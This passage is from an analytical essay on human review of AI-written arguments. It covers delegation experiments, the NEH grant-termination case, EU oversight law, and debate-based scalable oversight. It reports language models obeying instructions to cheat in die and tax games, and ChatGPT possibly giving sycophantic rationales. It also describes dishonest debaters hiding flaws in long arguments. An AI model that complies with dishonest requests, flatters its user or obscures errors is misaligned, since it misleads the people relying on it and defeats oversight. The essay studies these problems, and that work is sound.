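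Green doubts that people are good at this. He points out that organizations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. People also have trouble checking written arguments. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. The reliance experiments showed that people judge an argument better when they already know something about the question, so this role suits the nurse better than the shopkeeper.

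Another view is that the human should set the goals and take responsibility for the result. If a model can write a good case for every option, its arguments can't settle the choice. Somebody still has to decide how many roadside births would be too many, and how much a better-staffed unit is worth to women who live an hour away from it. This is the best argument for keeping people in charge of the vote, because it would hold even if the model made no factual errors.

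Sharma and colleagues give a reason why people should answer such questions themselves. They hold that each person must discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for a user's risks disempowering that user, even when the substitution is well intended. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead that person about which species live there, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think.

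The view fits private life better than public office. The nurse may discover that she cares most about emergencies, but she votes on behalf of everyone in the district, including people with other priorities, so she needs values she can defend to them.

Sharma and colleagues also studied how often people give up these judgements. They used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most serious cases, such as a user who relied on Claude for all moral judgements, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations for each type of problem. But moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health or society, and less than 1 percent of those about software development.

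Users often asked for a verdict or a script and accepted it with little objection. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with moderate or severe risk. People may like being told what to do, at least at first, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that a decision was their own.

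These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers couldn't see what people did after a conversation. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, but this count misses people who never noticed or never mentioned it. The ratings are also rough. The main model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

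### What happens when people only set the goal

A person who chooses the goal but leaves the means to a machine may not be the one who decides. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report for them.

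| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results among those who did. According to the researchers, people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. People who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, but they can't avoid noticing the lie if they have to write a rule that reports every roll of one as a six.

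The chair can take the same comfort in asking for "the strongest case for closing", because the model may leave out, without being told to, that the hospital stopped advertising for obstetricians. The comparison is imperfect because asking for one side of an argument is legitimate, unlike misreporting a die roll. The chair becomes dishonest when they present the result as a balanced assessment.

Köbis and colleagues also compared language models with people who carried out someone else's written instructions. In the version published in *Nature*, people obeyed only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in a game about declaring income for tax. Explicitly forbidding the specific lie was the most effective way to stop the models, especially when the ban came at the end of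 the user's instructions.

The models in these tests, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also small. But the result suggests that hospitals could lose a safeguard without noticing, since a secretary asked by the chair to write a misleading memo might object or tell a colleague. When written instructions were the only way to delegate, people asked machines to cheat about as often as other people in the die game, and only slightly more often in the tax game. Much of the danger therefore comes from how readily machines comply.

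After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people that option, or even making it the default. For the board, this would mean that the person who sets the goal also has to state what the memo may leave out.

### Checking the facts

A person could take the more modest role of checking facts and leave the rest to the model. The nurse showed that this is useful when she found the summer driving time. Checking facts is also a definite task with a definite result, which makes it easier to do well than deciding whether a whole argument is convincing.

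But a memo can pass every check and still be one-sided. Software may also take over much of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, so that people can focus on what does. If the board's members only verified figures, they might spend their week on work a program could do and never discuss how much a longer drive matters. The nurse's check mattered because she had already decided which figure would affect her vote.

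### Stepping back where machines do better

Some people think the human should do less, because review adds errors when the model is better than its reviewer. Green doesn't share this view, but his survey of the evidence gives it considerable support. People often reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden advice to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. There are exceptions. One study found that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

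Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to improve on a good model. Suppose a model chooses correctly between two options in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer overrides 40 percent of its wrong recommendations and 10 percent of its right ones. She corrects four of the ten mistakes but spoils nine of the 90 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 90 to 85 percent. Review improves accuracy only if:

(share of wrong recommendations overridden) / (share of right ones overridden) > a / (1 − a)

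Here *a* is again the share of the model's recommendations that are right, and the left side is the likelihood ratio of an override. If the model is right 70 percent of the time, a reviewer needs a ratio above 2.3. At 90 percent she needs more than 9, and at 99 percent more than 99. With a very accurate model, even a careful reviewer could do more harm than good by overriding it.

This argument requires a way to check which answers are right. Researchers can compare a forecast of winter driving times with the ambulances' actual times. They can't do this for the vote on the unit, which has no right answer. A model might forecast the number of roadside births better than any member of the board and still have no special authority to decide how many are acceptable.

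Green rejects both routine human review and full automation as general solutions. He says an agency should improve an algorithm or stop using it if it needs frequent overrides to be safe. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it and to get public approval. The justification must include evidence that any planned human review works, which other policies assume. His proposal puts responsibility on the leaders who choose the system. It would not replace the board's judgement about the unit, but it could stop a hospital from introducing chatbot memos based only on a promise that members will read them.

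### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders argued publicly over the same question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and think it should in many cases. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

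Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often desirable to let it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills's follow-up article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to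 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction usefully separates forecasting roadside births from deciding how many to accept, but it is less clear for work between the two. Writing a memo is a task, but the shopkeeper's vote followed from it, and closing a public maternity unit is an act of government. The hospital could let a model forecast driving times without review if the model's forecasts had proved better than the staff's. The board would still have to decide how long a drive is acceptable, preferably before anyone asks the model to argue for an answer.

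## What the law asks of reasons and of the people who review them

Judges sometimes have to determine whether an official really made a decision, and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A federal court in New York faced both questions in May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds research, museums and archives. In April 2025, officials ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, after using ChatGPT to write reasons for ending many of them. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued and won.

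### How the officials chose the grants

In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A".

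On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. Both were officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created to cut spending, and neither had any earlier experience of government, administering grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

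Fox then turned to the grants that staff had marked N/A, looking for more to terminate. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and requested a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets as "DEI rationales", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the resulting lists to the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald.

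Congress gave the power to award these grants to the chair, who must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens. McDonald didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but added in the same email, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the agency.

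The letters gave different reasons from the spreadsheets. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, did not comply with the grant terms, and had to end so that the agency could spend the money on furthering the President's agenda. Nobody had checked whether the recipients had broken any terms. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a historian whose project had nothing to do with DEI could not have learned from it that she needed to say so.

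### The history of plastics

One of the grants paid for *How the City Became Plastic*, a study of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT classified the project as related to DEI, in a response that ended with the tag "#DEI". Its explanation was that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", with effects on waste management and infrastructure codes.

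Apart from the tag, this is a fair summary of the project, and a reviewer who checked every fact in it against the description would find no mistake. But it does not explain how those facts lead to the conclusion. A reviewer would notice this only by asking what DEI means and which part of the project relates to it. Fox had supplied no definition, so he had no standard for calling an answer wrong. The words "at all" also meant that a weak connection was enough for a yes.

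Other answers had similar gaps.

| Project | ChatGPT's answer | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | Yes | The work celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
| Saving recordings of Boston Pops concerts | Yes | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Publishing the inscribed laws of ancient Rome | Yes | The edition adds to understanding of Roman history and law |
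| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | The project recognizes these veterans' contributions |
| Discussions of war literature with veterans in West Texas | No | The project focuses on veterans |

McMahon compared the two projects for veterans and concluded that the difference between them was race. Her comparison works like the paired questions that Arcuschin and colleagues used to find unfaithful reasoning.

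### Who reviewed the reasons

McMahon wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. She thought the lack of reasoning in so many of the answers supported this. That would be a form of sycophancy, but her remark is a cautious inference, and the opinion describes no test of it. Nobody seems to have asked ChatGPT the same question in neutral words, or asked it why each grant did not relate to DEI. The low threshold in Fox's question could alone explain many of the answers, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. The ruling doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

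McMahon's finding about Fox and Cavanaugh is firmer. She found no evidence that either had meaningfully reviewed whether a rationale made sense. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies that he made up his own mind afterwards. But the government could not name any grant that he had decided not to terminate after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

A reviewer who never disagrees may still be reviewing properly. The agency's own chairs had accepted the council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, and McMahon did not criticize them for it. Outside experts, staff and the council had all examined an application before it reached the chair, so the chair had good reason to trust the result. Fox had only a short description and an answer to a vague question. It is much harder to defend his agreeing with such answers in every known case,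 particularly when they include the one about plastics.

McDonald said under oath that one of the rationales lawyers showed him mischaracterized the grant and that others gave no basis for calling a project DEI. But he lacked the power to refuse, which is one of the conditions for a decision to be a person's own. He later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon, who called his signature a "fig leaf", did not accept this, because McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others, and because he had written in an email that the decision was DOGE's.

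The government also argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to the excuse used by comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She held that AI-generated classifications are the government's own under the Constitution when it adopts them as part of its official actions. She added that lawyers who file briefs with case citations invented by AI could make the same excuse, but most have accepted their punishment.

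This part of the ruling could apply well beyond grants. An official who adopts a model's reasons is responsible for them as if they were the official's own, whether or not anyone read them first.

### Why the terminations were unlawful

McMahon ruled the terminations unlawful on grounds that would all have applied even if Fox had written every rationale by hand. Her ruling did not prohibit officials from using AI to review grants.

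The grant terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because officials ended grants for expressing views they disliked and for being associated with the Biden administration. The terminations also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because officials used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to end. For example, Fox testified that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". DOGE also had no authority over the grants, because Congress had never given it any.

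ChatGPT mattered mainly as a source of evidence. The lawyer Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, points out that the officials' exchanges with ChatGPT recorded their motives with unusual candour, and that such a "smoking gun" is extremely rare in constitutional cases. Officials seldom write down that they are cancelling a grant because of the race of the people it concerns, but here ChatGPT wrote it for them in hundreds of cases.

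Ascher also writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's output as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations, but according to the opinion, officials marked only 1,057 grants as DEI and ended the others because they were awarded during the Biden years. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 from those years survived, so a grant without the DEI label was very likely to end too. It is therefore uncertain how much the rationales affected the outcome. McMahon treats the label as the reason for the 1,057 terminations, as the officials did. But if most of those grants would have ended anyway, the rationales resemble the arguments that Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe, which a person could lose without changing their conclusion. The court didn't have to settle this, because both reasons for ending grants were unconstitutional.

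The court also did not decide the claim that would have tested the quality of the rationales most directly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency failed to examine the relevant data or to explain its decision satisfactorily. The rationale about plastics would probably have failed this test. But recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether a court like McMahon's could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won everything they could have gained from the claim. Her opinion therefore offers little guidance on how good an AI-written reason must be when an authorized official pursues a lawful aim.

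McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but didn't require it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In November, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about DEI-related grants to University of California researchers, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so it doesn't settle the NEH appeal.

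### Reasons that come too late

US courts' main rule about after-the-fact reasons comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers convert shares they had bought during its reorganization into shares in the new company. The commission relied on principles that it believed courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the order. The government's lawyers also defended the order on other grounds, including the commission's experience. The Court held that an agency's order can be upheld only on the grounds the agency itself relied on.

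The rule gives agencies a reason to think before they act, since their lawyers can't repair a bad explanation in court. But an agency that loses can still decide the case again. The commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result with new reasons drawn from its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. A language model makes this second attempt much easier, because the agency can have new reasons within minutes.

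*Chenery* also does not guard against false reasons that an official prepares before the decision. Suppose the hospital board were a US federal agency. The chair wanted the rooms for surgery and had the chatbot's case for closing the maternity unit before the vote. If the board adopted that case as its official explanation, a court that applied only *Chenery* would have no objection, because the reasons would be on record when the board decided.

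In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the reason that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Ross said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, that his staff had looked for a department to request it, and that the Justice Department asked only after Commerce had approached it. The Court found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. The census went ahead without the question.

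The Court held that the evidence could have supported Ross's choice, but rejected his explanation because it did not match how he had reached his decision. In the terms used here, he had offered an adequate justification that was a false explanation. The vote on this point was five to four. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate reason. The majority agreed that officials may have unstated motives, including political ones, alongside their stated reasons, and that courts should rarely look beyond the reasons an agency gives.

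These rules helped bring out the facts in the NEH case, though they did not decide it. The government at first gave McMahon 27 documents as the complete record of the terminations. None showed who had selected the grants or how. In December 2025, she ordered the government to add the missing material, because a court that hasn't seen what officials used can't tell whether their stated reasons are the real ones. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the first evidence that anyone had used ChatGPT.

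### A pretext that reads well

The NEH rationales were easy to attack because they were poor. Suppose Fox had instead asked ChatGPT for a scholarly objection to each project, such as a weak method or overlap with earlier work, and put it in the letter. The historian of plastics would have received a specific and lawful reason for losing her grant. The criticism might even have been fair, since most projects have some weakness.

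A court applying *Chenery* would not catch this, because the reason would come with the decision. A court applying *Department of Commerce* could, since the Court there rejected a reason that was adequate in itself. But the evidence against Ross came from emails and testimony, not from a flaw in the reason. A judge with only the letter can learn as little from it as the board member could from her convincing page.

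The challengers would therefore need evidence of how the agency reached the decision in the letter, and a good pretext makes that evidence harder to obtain. Courts normally review an agency's decision on the record the agency supplies, and allow a search for hidden motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. In the NEH case, the gaps in the record were obvious. An agency that filed 1,400 sensible explanations, each with a supporting document, would give a judge much less reason to order a search.

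Some evidence would remain even if every letter were persuasive. If a model found serious faults in every project about Black history and none in similar projects about Victorian poets, comparing the decisions would reveal the pattern. The time taken would also be evidence, because a model saves officials the time needed to write reasons but not the time needed to read applications. Two officials who started on 12 March and finished by 1 April would each have had to deal with about 35 grants a day, weekends included, to get through 1,477. That is enough time to skim short descriptions but not to weigh scholarly objections to full applications.

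The request to the model would be the most direct evidence, which is one argument for keeping prompts on file. Without a duty to keep them, they may be lost. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon refused to impose sanctions because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. In a case with better-written reasons, the lost messages might be the only proof.

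McMahon's order allows the agency to take future action on "lawful and individualized grounds". An agency acting in good faith needs that freedom, but a model could produce individualized grounds for every cancelled grant. McMahon would read them knowing how the first terminations came about, while a judge in a new case with a different agency would not have that background.

### The EU's rules for reviewers

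The American rules mostly apply when somebody challenges a decision. The European Union's AI Act instead sets requirements for the system and its reviewers in advance. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts.

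Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Fox would have met only part of this standard. He had the authority to reject ChatGPT's answers, but he couldn't interpret them because he didn't know what "DEI" meant in them. McDonald had the relevant knowledge but not the authority. Article 14 would probably not have covered either man, though, even in Europe, because research grants are not essential public benefits.

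Article 14 covers what reviewers are able to do, but it sets no test of what they do. An agency could train its staff on automation bias, give them a button for rejecting recommendations, and never measure whether they catch any errors. Awareness of the bias may not help much. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a warning did not stop people who got no feedback from following a consistently wrong adviser. The Act comes closer to requiring an actual check for one kind of system, those that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

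Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system seriously harms them. They can ask the organization that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A justification alone would not satisfy this right. The NEH letters would not have satisfied it, since they didn't mention ChatGPT. McDonald, whose name was on them, couldn't have described ChatGPT's role even if a recipient had asked.

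To answer such a request, an organization must know what its reviewers did with the output. It may not know, or it may ask a model to write the answer, in which case the affected person receives another fluent text and has few means of checking it. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to test whether the stated elements drove the decision, for example by changing one of them and running the case again. The article also helps only people who know they can ask.

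These rules have had little chance to work so far. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same list of uses, so it will probably matter little before December 2027.

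### When a human signature is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, decisions that a law authorizes, and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, present their own view and contest the decision.

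The word "solely" gives organizations an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the system recommends. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines from 2018, under which human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them doesn't count.

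The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrets and explained the method only in outline. It also argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

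The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could then say it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. Like McMahon, the Court focused on what had determined the result rather than on who had formally made the decision. The same reasoning might apply to a language model that recommends which benefit claims to refuse, if officials nearly always follow its recommendations.

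In SCHUFA, the Court didn't say how much a reviewer must contribute or set a threshold for when a decision draws strongly on a score. An official who overrides 2 recommendations in 100 may be careless or may be working with an excellent system, and the rate alone doesn't show which. If regulators set a fixed override rate, organizations could meet it by overriding a few recommendations at random.

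Written reasons could make it harder to see how much a decision depends on the model. If officials respond to rationales as MIT Solve's screeners did, a benefits agency that adds rationales to its recommendations may get decisions that depend more on the model. Yet each file would have a paragraph of reasons above an official's name, so it would look more like a person's work than a file with only a score. An inspector who reads the files might conclude that Article 22 doesn't apply. The inspector would learn more by comparing the recommendations with the outcomes and by asking officials what they looked at besides the rationale.

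In February 2025, the Court of Justice also set a requirement for explanations, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula alone was not enough. A language model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its output. If a model recommended refusing a claim and its explanation was inaccurate in this way, the explanation would not meet the Court's requirement, but the claimant would find it hard to show this without access to the system.

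None of these European rules would apply to the vote on the maternity unit. Closing it is not a decision about one identifiable person, and a general-purpose chatbot that drafts a memo for a board is not a high-risk system. The women who use the unit would have to rely on whatever duties their national law places on public bodies to consult people and give reasons. The chair could meet many of these duties with the page the chatbot wrote, unless somebody found out how it was written.

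## Procedures that make generated arguments more informative

The law leaves a hospital board largely free to use a chatbot's memos as it likes, but the board can adopt its own procedures, and several could make generated arguments more useful to its members. Researchers have tested some of these on human judges, while others are based only on what is known about how people and models behave.

### Writing down a view first

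A board member can guard against anchoring by writing down her criteria before she opens a memo, as the retired nurse did. If she also records a provisional view and her confidence in it, she can tell afterwards how much the memo changed her mind.

No experiment described here isolates the effect of writing a view down, because the researchers who collected first answers did so in every group. Their results show, however, that writing a view down first gives limited protection. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge statements about COVID-19 and record their answers and confidence. GPT-4o then argued for an assigned answer. When it argued against a correct first answer, 51 percent of people gave that answer up, compared with 75 percent when it argued against a wrong one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so a change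 of mind was only weak evidence that the model was right.

People can also write criteria to fit a conclusion. The chair could declare, for example, that no unit with fewer than 500 births a year is safe. Colleagues can challenge that figure more easily if they see it before the arguments arrive. Members should keep their provisional views private, since anyone who announces a view may feel bound to defend it.

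### Asking without showing a leaning

If a member hides her leaning, a sycophantic model has less to agree with. She can list the options, ask what counts for and against each, and leave out phrases such as "I don't see how we can keep this unit going". She can paste in the finance department's figures without the department's conclusion. Starting a new conversation with the memory feature off prevents earlier messages from revealing her leaning. She can also repeat the request with the options in reverse order to see whether the order affects the answer.

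The experiments on sycophancy are a reason to withhold people's prior beliefs from the models that argue before them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had no group in which the models knew those beliefs, so they could not measure how much the precaution helped.

Neutral wording doesn't remove a leaning the model already has. The facts in the request can also reveal what the user thinks, for example if she mentions the cost of temporary doctors but not the 55-minute drive.

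### Asking for the best case for every option

An argument for one option leaves out the case for the others, so the obvious remedy is to request arguments for every option. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this on 192 people. Each answered four two-choice questions, about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer and then questioned a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. The model's answer was correct for three of the four questions. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation.

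Reading both arguments made people less ready to follow the model. On average, the odds they gave to its answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold among people who hadn't read both arguments. They were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. But their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Final accuracy was 73 percent with both arguments and 69 percent without them, and the model alone scored 75 percent. People who read both arguments also gave probabilities that matched the truth less well.

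This is partly a problem of false balance, in which a weak option gains standing because it appears beside a strong one. The net effect on accuracy depends on how often the model's own answer is right:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × G − a × L

Here *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right, *G* is the gain in accuracy on questions the model gets wrong, and *L* is the loss on questions it gets right. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, a loss of 4 points on the questions it gets right cancels a gain of 12 on the rest. At 95 percent, a loss of 1 point cancels a gain of 19. Hearing both sides is therefore most useful when nobody has a reliable recommendation to follow, as with the vote on the maternity unit.

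A board can also limit false balance by dropping bad options early. If someone proposed closing the larger unit and sending its patients to the small one, the model could write a good page for that plan too, even though the small unit has two vacant obstetricians' posts. The plan would fail any sensible staffing criterion, and the board could record that reason and drop it. For the remaining options, members should ask how strong the evidence is for each point and accept a shorter page where the case is weak. They should also include options between closing and staying open, such as a smaller unit run by midwives.

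### Debate instead of consultancy

Models that write their arguments separately don't have to respond to each other. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds and try to expose each other's errors. A judge who knows less than they do then decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

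Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person who questions one model about its answer is in much the same position as that judge. The shopkeeper was worse off because he had only the chair's memo and couldn't question its author.

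In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the language models could read. The models could quote from a story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. The table compares this study's result with two later ones. The first figure in each cell is accuracy before the arguments or, for Khan and colleagues, accuracy without arguments.

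| Human judges | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 60% to 78% | 60% to 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 61% to 60% | 63% to 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 51% to 49% | 41% to 58% |

The large gains in the first row depended on a task in which only the models had all the information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

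Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it preferred, which is closer to how people use chatbots. When the model argued alone, it convinced judges about equally whether its choice was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected far more of its wrong choices and slightly more of its right ones. Like asking for both cases, debate leads judges to reject some right choices, but it seems to help them more.

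In the COVID-19 experiment, 68 people judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies, spending about 11 minutes on each. The models had reference sources to cite in both. Among people whose general beliefs about the disease agreed with mainstream science, accuracy rose from 64 to 71 percent with debate and fell from 63 to 56 percent with consultancy. Among sceptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was about five percentage points and could have been due to chance.

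Carro and colleagues ran a harder test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects with no hidden text to quote from. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. The debate group's accuracy improved by 16 points, more than chance would easily explain. It started 10 points below the consultancy group and finished 9 points above it, at 58 percent, so its judges were still wrong very often. With roughly 100 people in each condition, chance could account for the final gap between the groups.

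Their most useful result for a board is that a majority vote of the judges' separate answers was right in 62.5 percent of groups after a debate, up from 43 percent before it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65 percent. Discussion among judges who had already read a debate left accuracy at about 62 percent. Board members could therefore record private votes before they discuss a debate, so that a confident speaker can't sway them all first.

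The results don't support having another language model pick the winner instead of a person. When language models judged the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the other models showed no clear change.

### Flaws buried in a long argument

A dishonest debater may win by making an argument too long to check. Suppose a model's argument that closing the unit will save money over ten years rests on forty assumptions about staffing, transport and rents. The opposing model confidently rejects the total but can't identify which assumption is wrong. If one of the forty is false and a judge has time to check five, she has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

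Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in debates between people before anyone tested it on current models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a way to address it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the flaw. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The models repeat the process on the disputed claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

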